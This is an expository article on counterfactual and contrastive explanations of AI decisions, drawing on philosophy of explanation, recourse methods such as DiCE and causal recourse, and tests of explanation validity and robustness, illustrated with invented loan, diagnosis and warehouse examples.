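# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of AI decisions: what they offer users and where they mislead

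## What counterfactual and contrastive explanations are

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are two ways of explaining a single result from an AI system, such as a refused loan or a suggested diagnosis. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this result rather than that one?" by giving only what separates the two. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Many AI systems are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, whose workings people can't read directly, so researchers often construct the explanation after the system has produced its result. Liao and Varshney (2021) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that even full transparency would not be enough to explain a system well, because what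 makes an explanation good depends on what its recipient already knows and wants it for.

Suppose a bank's scoring system rejects a woman's loan application. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She mostly wants to know whether the bank had her details right and what would have to change before she applies again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the kind of explanation that would help her: if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, she would have got the loan.

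A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia when a diagnostic system returns heart failure is in a different position. She is the decision-maker, the person who uses the system's advice to decide, and she isn't trying to change the input, which describes her patient. She wants to know why the system returned heart failure rather than pneumonia. She should reconsider if the answer is a finding she overlooked, but not if it is an error in the record. A list of all the evidence for heart failure would mostly repeat findings that the two illnesses share, such as breathlessness. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call such a list a unilateral explanation, one that justifies the system's answer without comparing it with an alternative. They cite earlier work by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians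 preferred explanations that compared the system's suggestion with the existing standard of care.

### The questions and what answers them

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) represented users' needs for explanation as questions they might ask. They compiled a bank of questions from the research literature and extended it by interviewing 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Some of the questions are about the system as a whole, its training data or its error rate. Five kinds are about an individual result, and the table matches these to types of explanation, using the loan as the running example.

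| The user asks | In the loan case | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result? | Why did the bank refuse me? | Feature attribution: a score for how much each input contributed. Or a rule: conditions that the case meets and that guarantee the result |
| Why not another result? | Why did it refuse me rather than approve me? | Contrastive explanation |
| How could the result change? | What would have got me the loan? | Counterfactual explanation |
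| What if this input were different? | What if I asked for less? | What-if inspection: the system's result for an input that the user picks |
| What would leave the result unchanged? | Would a small pay rise have made any difference? | Semi-factual explanation: "even if you had earned £2,000 more, the bank would still have refused". A rule can also serve |

The distinction between contrastive and counterfactual methods is loose. Liao and colleagues group the two together in their scheme and match them to the questions "why", "why not" and "how to be that". Feature attribution has a narrower use. LIME, a well-known feature attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, fits a simple linear model to the system's results on them, and reports that model's weights. The applicant can learn from those weights that income counted heavily against her, but not how much more income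 would have been enough.

Semi-factuals, or "even if" explanations, are less familiar, though people use them all the time. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes a runner who takes a legal painkiller, suffers fatigue as a side effect and loses her race by milliseconds. People readily blame the painkiller if she could have taken another one without the side effect, but they blame it less if she would have had the same fatigue even with the other one. An "even if" explanation makes a suspected cause seem less responsible, so the loan applicant could use one to stop worrying about an input that made no difference.

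In practice, users mostly seem to ask a bare "why". *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. It sorts five questions from one participant, and four of them are "why" questions. This is thin evidence about other users, since it comes from one person with long experience of AI systems. But the bare "why" matters because it is an incomplete question on the view that most philosophers and psychologists of explanation hold.

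### Fact and foil

Peter Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that not every cause of an event explains it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but we normally mention only the spark. The same cause can also explain an event to one person but not to another. An Indian peasant blames a famine on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames it on the government's failure to stock food. Lipton says their answers differ because the peasant is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

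The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative in the "rather than" clause. (Lipton often calls the fact the "effect" in this paper.) For an AI system, the fact is the result the system gave, and the foil is the alternative result the user compares it with.

Lipton rejects the idea that we can answer a contrastive question by explaining the fact and adding that it ruled out the foil, because sometimes both could have occurred. In his example, Smith contracted paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Both could have fallen ill, yet "why Smith rather than Jones?" is still a good question. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different test, which is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. That test is too easy to pass. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it passes even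 when Jones had syphilis too, and in that case it doesn't explain why only Smith developed paresis.

Lipton proposes that the answer must be a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones had none. Breathlessness may have helped to produce the result "heart failure", but it doesn't answer the doctor who expected pneumonia, because pneumonia also causes breathlessness. Lipton admits that he has not said exactly what makes something a counterpart, or what to do when there are several differences, some with opposing effects. The second gap is serious for AI, because two cases or two diagnoses will nearly always differ in many ways and somebody has to choose which differences to mention.

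### Many possible answers, or only two

People use "counterfactual" for either a cause or an outcome that did not occur, which has caused much confusion. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) uses "foil" for the outcome and "counterfactual" only for the cause. A counterfactual explanation therefore starts from a changed input, and a contrastive explanation from a different result.

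Miller's toy example, a system that labels pictures of arthropods, shows how much counterfactual and contrastive explanations can differ. His table lists a beetle as having six legs, two compound eyes and two wings, a fly as having six legs, five compound eyes and two wings, and a spider as having eight legs, eight eyes that are not compound, and no wings. None of the three has a stinger. Suppose the system uses only this table and labels a picture "beetle". The smallest change that would give another label is from two eyes to five, which would make the label "fly". This counterfactual explanation is correct, but it doesn't help someone who expected "spider". The contrastive explanation for that person is that the animal has six legs, whereas a spider has eight. A counterfactual aimed at "spider" would have to change the number of legs, the number and type of eyes, and the wings, which is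 much more than the user needed to hear.

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are nearly the same when a decision has only two possible results. If a bank can only approve or refuse, the foil to a refusal is approval, so nobody has to guess it, and an input whose change would have brought approval also separates the two results. Buçinca and colleagues observe the same about systems with two classes, and they complain that researchers often conflate the two types of explanation in general.

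Even here, the two kinds of explanation differ somewhat. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber in which a contrast can hold between two properties of one thing, between two things, or between one thing at two times. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary, or why it refuses her now when it approved her last year. The system has two possible results in each case, but saying what would have got her the loan directly addresses only the first question.

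A remark by Lipton helps explain why people often conflate counterfactual and contrastive explanations. He thinks that when we compare Smith with Jones, we would often rather compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we use Jones instead. With an AI system, anyone with access can make the direct comparison, at least for the system's own behaviour, by changing one input and running it again.

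### Two arguments that brought them into AI

Miller based his argument on a survey of more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His main conclusion was that when people ask why an event P happened, they want to know why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. He also concluded that people select one or two causes from many, that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that explaining is a social act in which the explainer considers what the other person believes.

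Contrastive questions appeal to designers for two reasons. Miller, drawing on Lipton, points out that they are often easier to answer, because the answer needs to give only the difference between two cases and can omit the other causes. A user who supplies a foil also shows which part of the system's behaviour she does not understand.

Users often leave the foil out. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it closed, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it, and each version has a different answer. Assuming "rather than not open it" doesn't help because, on Lipton's account, a full answer would have to give every cause. People infer the foil from tone and context, but an AI system needs another source. The usual substitute is the closest alternative in the model, but Buçinca and colleagues object that this may not be the one the person had in mind.

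Van Bouwel and Weber dispute the premise that every why-question is contrastive. They hold that some simply ask how a thing came about, with no implied foil, and that people ask these out of curiosity and save contrasts for surprises. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a further doubt from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrasts perfectly well. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations to AI researchers for a practical reason, which is that they are simpler to produce than an account of the whole model. This reason seems safer to rely on than Miller's evidence, which makes it likely that contrasts suit people but comes from people explaining things to one another. Experiments would have to show whether it carries over to software.

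Wachter and colleagues approached explanation from the perspectives of law and of the person subject to the decision. They observed that most work on explanation tried to convey the system's internal state. They doubted that a lay person could ever receive a meaningful account of that state, because a modern network may have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items. The system's owner may also have trade secrets to protect. To avoid both problems, they proposed describing how the result depends on facts outside the system, such as the applicant's income, without disclosing its internal workings. They wanted such statements to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a better one later.

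Wachter and colleagues found support in the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. They adapted this to the form "if q were false, S would not believe p", in which q explains S's belief whether or not the belief is sensible. In their example, a woman trusts a man more because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him so much" is a true explanation of her belief, but it does not show whether Capricorns are trustworthy. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation of an AI result describes the system's behaviour without showing whether that behaviour is right.

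They also acknowledged that many different changes would usually have altered a result, and a single counterfactual shows only one of them. It may involve something the person can't change, when another would have shown her something she can. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race played no part. They proposed offering several varied counterfactuals together.

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) connects the two arguments by observing that the counterfactual explanation of Wachter and colleagues is contrastive in Miller's sense, because it points to changes in the input that would have led to a different outcome. This is reasonable for approve-or-refuse decisions, the case Wachter and colleagues mainly had in mind.

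### What people would change and what they call the cause

A counterfactual explanation may not pick out the main cause of a result, as one of Byrne's examples suggests. A friend can win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. She chooses between two sealed envelopes, one with an easy sum (such as 7 × 3) and one with a hard sum (such as 67 × 83). She picks envelope A, gets the hard sum, and fails.

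Byrne's group gave people the same facts and asked for the friend's best explanation, varying only its opening words. When the explanation began "it wouldn't have happened if…", people tended to continue with her choosing the other envelope, which was within her control. When it began "it happened because…", they mentioned the 30 seconds, the lack of pen and paper, her weak mathematics or her bad luck as often as anything she controlled.

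According to Byrne, people imagine a set of possibilities in both cases but use different cues to select from it. To explain what happened, they look for a strong cause that covaries with the outcome, meaning one that tends to be present when the outcome occurs and absent when it doesn't. To explain what could have happened instead, they look for whatever they can most easily replace with an alternative, and a second envelope on the table is an easy alternative. After a car crash, for example, people say that the drunk driver was the cause, but that the victim would have been safe if he had driven home by his usual route.

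Byrne gives the example of a message that tells an applicant, "if you had asked for $2k less, you would have received the loan". The applicant could have changed the size of her request, and the message may be excellent advice. But the system may have refused her mostly because of a short credit history, and if she reads the message as the cause of her refusal, she will misunderstand how the bank treats people like her. Byrne's participants were explaining the misfortunes of people in stories, so it is an inference, though a plausible one, that readers of automated messages make this mistake.

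### What studies measure

Researchers who test explanations on people measure several different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating one measure as a substitute for another.

Satisfaction is how helpful or clear people rate an explanation. Trust is their confidence in the system, which researchers often measure by questionnaire. A person can score high on both without having learned anything. Objective understanding is how accurately a person predicts the system's results on new cases, usually after seeing a run of earlier cases with their explanations. Counterfactuals in particular can easily satisfy people without giving them much understanding. A reader may well like the sentence about £45,000 because it is short, clear and about her, but it describes the system's behaviour at only one point, so she has to guess how the system treats somebody with a higher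 income and more debt.

Reliance is what people do with advice, as distinct from how they feel about it. Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Miller suggests that if an explanation is meant to win trust, a convincing account may serve the explainer better than the true one, even though the person who asked wanted to understand. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the advice is good or bad will raise both trust and overreliance.

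Understanding a system does not guarantee that people will rely on it appropriately either. Somebody who knows the Capricorn rule can predict every judgement it produces, but she needs to know something about people that the rule does not contain to see that the judgements are bad.

Decision accuracy is the share of correct decisions that a person makes with the system's help, and lasting skill is how well the person decides later without it. Accuracy can rise while lasting skill stays the same or falls. In an invented example, a doctor judges 65 of 100 cases correctly by herself, and the system is right in 80. If she follows it every time, her accuracy rises to 80, but she overrelies in all 20 cases that it gets wrong. When the hospital switches the system off, she is back at 65, or lower if she is out of practice. This would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. Reducing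 overreliance can also make users less satisfied. Buçinca and colleagues note that making people decide before they see the advice reduces overreliance, but that people tend to dislike it.

Reliance and decision accuracy do not apply to the loan applicant, because she is not using the system's advice to make a decision. She needs recourse, which means steps she can take to get a better decision later. A high rating for the bank's letter is weak evidence that she could take those steps.

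## How the explanations are computed and what they assume

Many different changes would have got the loan applicant approved, so a program that explains her refusal needs a rule for choosing which one to report. Wachter and colleagues chose the smallest change that works. If x is the applicant's real data and x′ is an altered copy, their program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

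λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the scoring model, f(x′) is the altered copy's score, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The squared term penalizes missing that target. The distance d(x, x′) is a single number for how much the altered copy differs from the real data. The weight λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to the size of the change.

An invented bank scores applicants as 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt, with both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the bank refuses her. It would have approved her if her income had been £10,000 higher or her debt £5,000 lower.

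The program finds either answer only if λ is large enough. If distance is measured in thousands of pounds and λ is 10, the sum is smallest when nothing changes, because any cut in debt adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. With λ at 100, the best altered copy has £4,500 less debt and scores 0.95, which is still a refusal. With λ at 1,000, the cut is £4,950 and the score is 0.995. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. If the program stops too early, its explanation lacks validity, meaning that the proposed change doesn't flip the result.

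For a neural network, the search works much like training, except that it adjusts the data instead of the network's weights. It can get stuck on a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. Other models need different methods. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) list several in *Algorithmic Recourse*, including genetic algorithms and logical solvers that guarantee the answer is the closest one.

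### The choice of distance

The program reports debt because cutting debt by 5 is a smaller change in pounds than raising income by 10. But a thousand pounds of income may not be comparable with a thousand pounds of debt. If incomes vary much more than debts from person to person, a gap of 5 in debt is more unusual than a gap of 10 in income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's typical spread, measured by the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance between people's values and the median value.

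In this example, the spread is 12 for income and 4 for debt. The table shows the effect on the bank's letter. It also includes a competing lender that uses the same scoring model but has customers whose debts vary more.

| Distance | Raise income by 10 | Cut debt by 5 | The letter mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In thousands of pounds | 10 | 5 | Debt |
| Divided by spreads of 12 and 4 | 0.83 | 1.25 | Income |
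| Divided by spreads of 12 and 8 (competing lender) | 0.83 | 0.63 | Debt |

The applicant gets a different reason each time the distance changes, although the model and her data stay the same. Both reasons are true, but she cannot tell from the letter that the bank could have sent the other one instead.

Wachter and colleagues found that an unscaled distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unscaled distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, far above the usual maximum of about 4. When they divided the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, the counterfactual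 kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

Scaling removes absurdities like this one, but the scaled distance is still a poor measure of effort. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the spread of the training data has little to do with how hard a change is for the person. They prefer to compare changes by the money, effort or time they require. These requirements differ between people. An applicant with rich parents, for example, might clear a debt of 5 in an afternoon. The lender mostly doesn't know what a change would require of a particular applicant.

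### Few changes, possible cases and several answers

How a program adds up the differences also affects how many inputs change. Wachter and colleagues add the absolute differences, which tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs and so shortens the explanation. Squaring the differences before adding them spreads the change over more inputs. For the invented bank, with no scaling, the closest approval would then raise income by 2 and cut debt by 4, because 2² + 4² = 20 is less than the 5² = 25 for a single change of 5. That is harder to explain, and the applicant would have to do two things instead of one.

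An altered case can be close to the real one and still be impossible. Image classifiers are the extreme example, since invisible changes to an image may flip their answer. Finding such a change is mathematically the same problem as finding a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered case is possible matters at least as much as how close it is. In their test on law school data, the search also produced impossible cases, with race values such as 0.3, until they restricted race to 0 or 1. Several of the counterfactuals for black students then included a change of race to white, which was at least good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

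Later methods also require the altered case to be plausible, for instance by searching only among kinds of cases that are common in the data. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from feasibility, which is whether the person could make the change. People with an applicant's profile and a better credit score surely exist, so the altered case is plausible, but the applicant can't set her credit score directly. Karimi and colleagues sort inputs into three types: immutable ones, such as race; ones that change only as a result of other things, such as a credit score; and actionable ones, which the person can change directly, such as a bank balance. Which inputs are actionable also depends on the person, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is a recent attempt to determine this for each individual.

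A lender that can't tailor its advice in the way *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* has in mind can offer several answers and let the applicant choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a widely used method for this called DiCE. It searches for a whole set of altered copies at once, and minimises

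average penalty for missing the target + λ₁ × average distance from the real data − λ₂ × diversity

For two answers, the diversity score is 1 − s², where s = 1/(1 + the distance between them). Two identical answers have s = 1 and a diversity of 0. With the bank's spreads of 12 for income and 4 for debt, "10 more income" and "5 less debt" are 0.83 + 1.25 = 2.08 apart, so their diversity is about 0.89. The diversity of "10 more income" and "11 more income" is about 0.15. For larger sets, DiCE uses the determinant of a table of all pairwise similarities. This determinant is also 0 when two answers are identical.

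DiCE also changes the penalty. Many models return a number between 0 and 1 and approve above 0.5, so a penalty based on the squared gap from 1 would keep favouring larger changes even after the person qualified. The DiCE penalty drops to zero once the altered copy is safely past the threshold. The program then reverses small changes one at a time, as long as the result stays flipped, so that the explanation lists fewer changes. Users can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or specify which inputs may change.

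On four public datasets, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid, and they varied more than those of earlier methods, but this variety put them further from the person's real data. Validity isn't guaranteed, because the search can get stuck. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's answers were valid on two credit datasets, but that the share fell as low as 68% on hospital triage data. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds constraints meant to make the answers more stable, and reports better validity in its own tests. DiCE remains a standard starting point, for example in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

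Counterfactuals can be varied and valid without being useful. In one example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model predicts that a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education will earn no more than $50,000. One of the counterfactuals for which it predicts a higher income is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. In the same census data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues filtered these out afterwards and noted that building the causal constraints into the search would be more efficient.

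### When one change causes another

Suppose the applicant follows the letter and earns 10 more by taking a job in another town, but borrows 3 to buy a car for the commute. Her income is now 40 and her debt 13, so she scores 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 and the bank refuses her again. The letter was still correct as an explanation, because it described an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, not 13.

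Karimi and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat the difference between a person's data and the counterfactual data as a list of things to do. They propose causal recourse instead, which looks for the easiest action that would change the decision, accounting for how the action's side effects change the score. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity depends on the others, with a term for factors particular to the individual.

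Suppose the applicant's debt = 0.3 × income + u, where u is the remainder. First, her present income of 30 and debt of 10 give u = 1. Second, the action sets her income to 40. Third, the equation gives her new debt, 0.3 × 40 + 1 = 13, which leads to the score of 0.7.

Under the same equations, each extra thousand of income adds 0.05 to her score directly but takes away 0.03 through the debt it brings, for a net gain of 0.02. To gain 0.5, she would need 25 more income, not 10. Scaled by the bank's own spreads, that is a distance of 25/12 = 2.08, while paying off 5 of debt is still a distance of 1.25. Paying off debt is now the better advice, although the same model and scaling previously led to the advice to raise income.

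She could also earn 10 more and pay off the 3 in new debt, which would put her where the letter described. But keeping her debt at 10 would take money and effort, which the original distance did not include because her debt stayed the same.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual leads, in general, to exactly the case it describes if and only if none of those inputs affects any other input. This condition is hard to meet with data about people. When it isn't met, the advice may not work, or it may require more change than necessary. In one of their examples, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and the applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. According to ordinary counterfactuals, he should raise his salary to $100,000 or his savings to $30,000. But if he saves 30% of what he earns, a salary of $85,000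 is enough, because his savings also rise to $28,000.

Another test used German credit data. A man of 32 had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risk. The ordinary method's advice was to wait six years, while the causal method's was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would take 42% less effort by the study's measure. Across 50 rejected people, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another.

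These percentages deserve some caution. Karimi and colleagues had already proved that their method can't do worse than ordinary advice when the causal model is right, so the experiment could only measure the size of its advantage. They estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same data. To compare a year of waiting with a sum of money, they divided each by its range, so deciding how to weigh different actions raises the same problem as choosing a distance.

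Knowing the causal equations is the harder requirement. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a follow-up by Karimi and colleagues proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. If we know only which quantities affect which, and not by how much, we can at most offer advice that works with high probability. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses a situation that seems more common in practice, where it is also uncertain which quantities affect which.

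Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating the inputs as independent, but argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that a counterfactual can be useful without one. A person who reads "if your income had been 40" can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly, and correcting an error in the record doesn't change her other inputs. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to find mistakes, but it doesn't help somebody who uses one to plan what to change.

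### What else the advice takes for granted

Even if an applicant takes on no new debt, the advice in her letter may be out of date by the time she reapplies. If the bank has raised its threshold from 1 to 1.1, it will refuse her, because her income of 40 and debt of 10 still score 1.0. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. The bank could add a margin and tell her to earn 12 more instead of 10, but if the threshold doesn't change, she will have done more than she needed to. Wachter and colleagues want lenders to honour the explanation even if the model changes, which would move the risk from the applicant to the bank.

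Barocas and colleagues think such explanations rest on several unstated assumptions, including that the model is stable and that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working longer hours. If the model also counts time in the current job, an applicant who changes jobs raises her income but resets her time in the job to zero, and she may still be rejected. Waiting for a raise improves both, so a smaller raise than the letter specified might be enough. If the letter mentions only income, she has no reason to suspect that changing jobs is risky.

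The advice also ignores the rest of her life. Staying in her present job might be sensible for getting the loan but foolish if another employer offers much better health insurance. A higher income might be worth pursuing even when the letter recommends something easier, since it would help her with far more than this loan.

Barocas and colleagues add that people often move towards a target gradually, or overshoot it. This is harmless at the invented bank, where more income always helps. But a more complex model might score people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, so an applicant who followed advice to stay in her job could do worse if she waited too long to reapply. Most loan decisions also set an interest rate, and the change that would get her a loan at a high rate may not be the one that would get her a low rate. She may not realise that a better rate was available.

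The lender usually settles these questions. It could choose the interest rate that suits its profits and explain how to get that rate. It could also steer the applicant's attention away from something she might want to contest, such as how much race counted in the decision.

Offering more answers reduces this power, but lenders have a reason to resist doing so, because the answers can reveal their model. The invented bank's two answers, an income of 40 with a debt of 10 and an income of 30 with a debt of 5, are both exactly on the line between approval and refusal. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can draw the whole line through them. Real models take more answers to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect that enough answers would eventually reveal them.

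### Comparing one answer with another

A contrastive explanation needs both a fact and a foil. When a system scores several possible answers, a simple method is to subtract the foil's score from the fact's score and report which inputs account for the difference. Here are invented figures for the doctor who expected pneumonia when the system returned heart failure.

| Finding | Adds to heart failure | Adds to pneumonia | Difference |
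|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Swollen ankles | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fever | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Breathlessness is the strongest evidence for heart failure, but it is absent from the contrast. The swollen ankles favour heart failure over the doctor's diagnosis, while the fever favours the doctor's. This contrast is close to what Lipton asked for, and it partly fills a gap he left, since the program can rank opposing differences by size.

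The subtraction is exact only when the scores are simple sums. In a neural network the inputs interact, so the program has to apply a feature attribution method to the difference between the scores, and any error in that method carries over into the explanation. The result also depends on the foil. A clot in the lung often comes with a swollen leg, so the ankles would probably count for less if that diagnosis were the foil. The program can take the runner-up as the foil, ask the doctor for hers, or predict it from the answers people usually give, as Buçinca and colleagues do.

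Planning systems, which work out a sequence of actions for reaching a goal, need another approach because there is no fixed list of answers to score. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) derives the foil from the user's question. For example, a user asks why the plan includes a certain action rather than leaving it out. The program turns "leaving it out" into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, and runs the same planner again. The user can then compare the new plan and its cost with the original, and ask another question if not satisfied.

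One example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves in a ring. The robots have to move two pallets, and the best plan takes 20.003 units of time. In that plan, Jerry carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 through shelves 4 and 5, which takes 9 units of travel. A user asks why Jerry goes from shelf 4 to shelf 5, so the program forbids that move and plans again. Going the other way round the ring would take Jerry 16 units. The planner might find a faster alternative, such as giving the pallet to Tom, but no new plan can take less than 20.003 units, because every plan that obeys the new constraint was also available before.

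This last point holds only if the original plan was the best one. Planners often return a plan that works but isn't the best, so the user's suggestion may lead to a better one, which Krarup and colleagues regard as a benefit. If the planner finds no new plan, the result is harder to interpret, because the user's idea may be impossible or the planner may have run out of time. If the system's map is wrong, the comparison will be wrong too, although a person who knows the warehouse may spot the error when she sees a strange detour.

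Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three domains and collected 168 questions about them. They classed 151 as contrastive, and the most common type was "why is this action used rather than not used?", with 75 questions. This fits Miller's claim that why-questions are contrastive, but it isn't strong support, because the researchers sorted the questions into these forms and may have supplied some of the foils themselves.

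### What calculation can settle

The conclusions above about the invented bank follow from its formula, the two spreads, and the assumed link between income and debt, so anyone can check them and no experiment could overturn them. Proofs like those of Karimi and colleagues are certain in the same way, and they are especially good at showing that advice can fail. But a proof that an answer is the closest under a given distance measure doesn't show whether that measure matches the applicant's circumstances, or whether she will understand the letter and act on it.

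Mothilal and colleagues tried to approximate a test of users' understanding without recruiting anyone. In place of a user, they built a small program that is given the original case and a few altered copies. It predicts that any new case will get the same result as whichever of these it most resembles. They compared it with the linear model that LIME produces, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the cases with the desired result without false alarms. On the census data, for new cases close to the original, the program scored 0.44 with four altered copies, and LIME's model scored 0.19.

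So the altered copies do contain usable information about how the model treats similar people. This doesn't show that people can extract it, because the stand-in, unlike a person, never misreads a sentence, forgets an example or mistakes advice for a cause. Mothilal and colleagues called a study with real people the gold standard and left it for future work. Only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations had tested it on users, according to a 2023 count by Delaney and colleagues cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper did include user tests, of explanations that give ranges of values as well as single points.

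## Tests of whether the explanation matches the system

Researchers can learn a lot about an explanation before anyone reads it. The most basic check is for validity, which means giving the system the altered case and seeing whether the result flips. For data in tables, such as loan applications, most current methods pass. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports a validity of 100% for every method it compares except the one by Wachter and colleagues, which reached about 85%.

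Valid explanations of the same decision can imply opposite advice. Suppose a bank approves loans of up to two years, because borrowers soon repay them, and loans of five years or more, because the instalments are small. It refuses an applicant who asks for three and a half years. One program generates the explanation that the bank would have approved a two-year loan, and another that it would have approved a five-year loan. Both explanations are true, but she would be wrong to read either as a general preference for shorter or longer loans.

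Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran eight methods on the same unfavourable predictions from neural networks, using four datasets on breast tumours, diabetes, wine and home-equity credit. Most of the methods returned a valid answer for every case, but they differed in how much they changed the inputs. On the credit data, even two settings of one method, RobX, changed the inputs by an average of 0.96 and 1.37 times their typical spread. This is only indirect evidence that the explanations conflict, since a larger change may go in the same direction as a smaller one. Because so many different answers can be true, the explanations people receive can also conceal that a system treats one group worse than another.

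### When the system or the data changes

Kostrzewa and Zięba mainly wanted to know what happens when the bank changes the system after sending the letter. They kept each explanation fixed and gave its altered case to changed versions of the original network. Each network had 200 changed versions, covering eight kinds of change, from a different architecture to retraining on the same data with different random starting weights.

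On the breast tumour data, retraining the model from new starting weights invalidated half of the explanations from Wachter and colleagues' method. This kind of retraining changed only about 4.6% of test predictions on average across the four datasets. The explanations are probably more fragile because the smallest sufficient change puts the altered case right next to the boundary between the two results, where a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the new result.

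Some methods come with a guarantee, but it covers only the kind of change they were designed for. APΔS, for example, has a statistical guarantee against small random adjustments to the network's weights. On the breast tumour data, 94% of its explanations survived such adjustments, but only 11% survived new starting weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that this doesn't contradict the guarantee. However, the adjustments were the mildest of the eight kinds of change, altering less than 1% of predictions.

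RobX was the most durable method, with at least 99.4% of its explanations surviving on average for every dataset and kind of change. In its stricter setting, it also required larger changes than any other method, so applicants would have to make more effort to get that durability. Durability scores can also make a method look better than it is when many of its explanations are invalid from the start. On the wine data, 93% of the valid explanations from the ROAR-LIME method survived, but only 73% of its explanations were valid to begin with, so it gave a lasting explanation in only 68% of cases.

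Small changes to the input can also change the explanation. If two routes to approval are almost equally short, correcting one figure in the applicant's record may switch the program from one to the other. Missing values cause a related problem because the program has to estimate them. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, the recourse offered by methods designed for robustness had a median validity of about 86% when one value was missing. All the methods did worse when three were missing.

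### Altered cases far from real data

An explanation can be valid and durable even if nobody could match the altered case. Laugel and colleagues, in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), proposed that a continuous path should connect the altered case to a real training case with the same result, without the result changing along the way. If there is no such path, the altered case is in an isolated region where no real example supports the system's behaviour.

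Laugel and colleagues showed that methods that explain an already trained system risk landing on such islands. They concluded that these methods still need the training data, which isn't always available. Their test is also fairly weak, since early experiments suggested that even the invisible changes that fool image classifiers would pass it.

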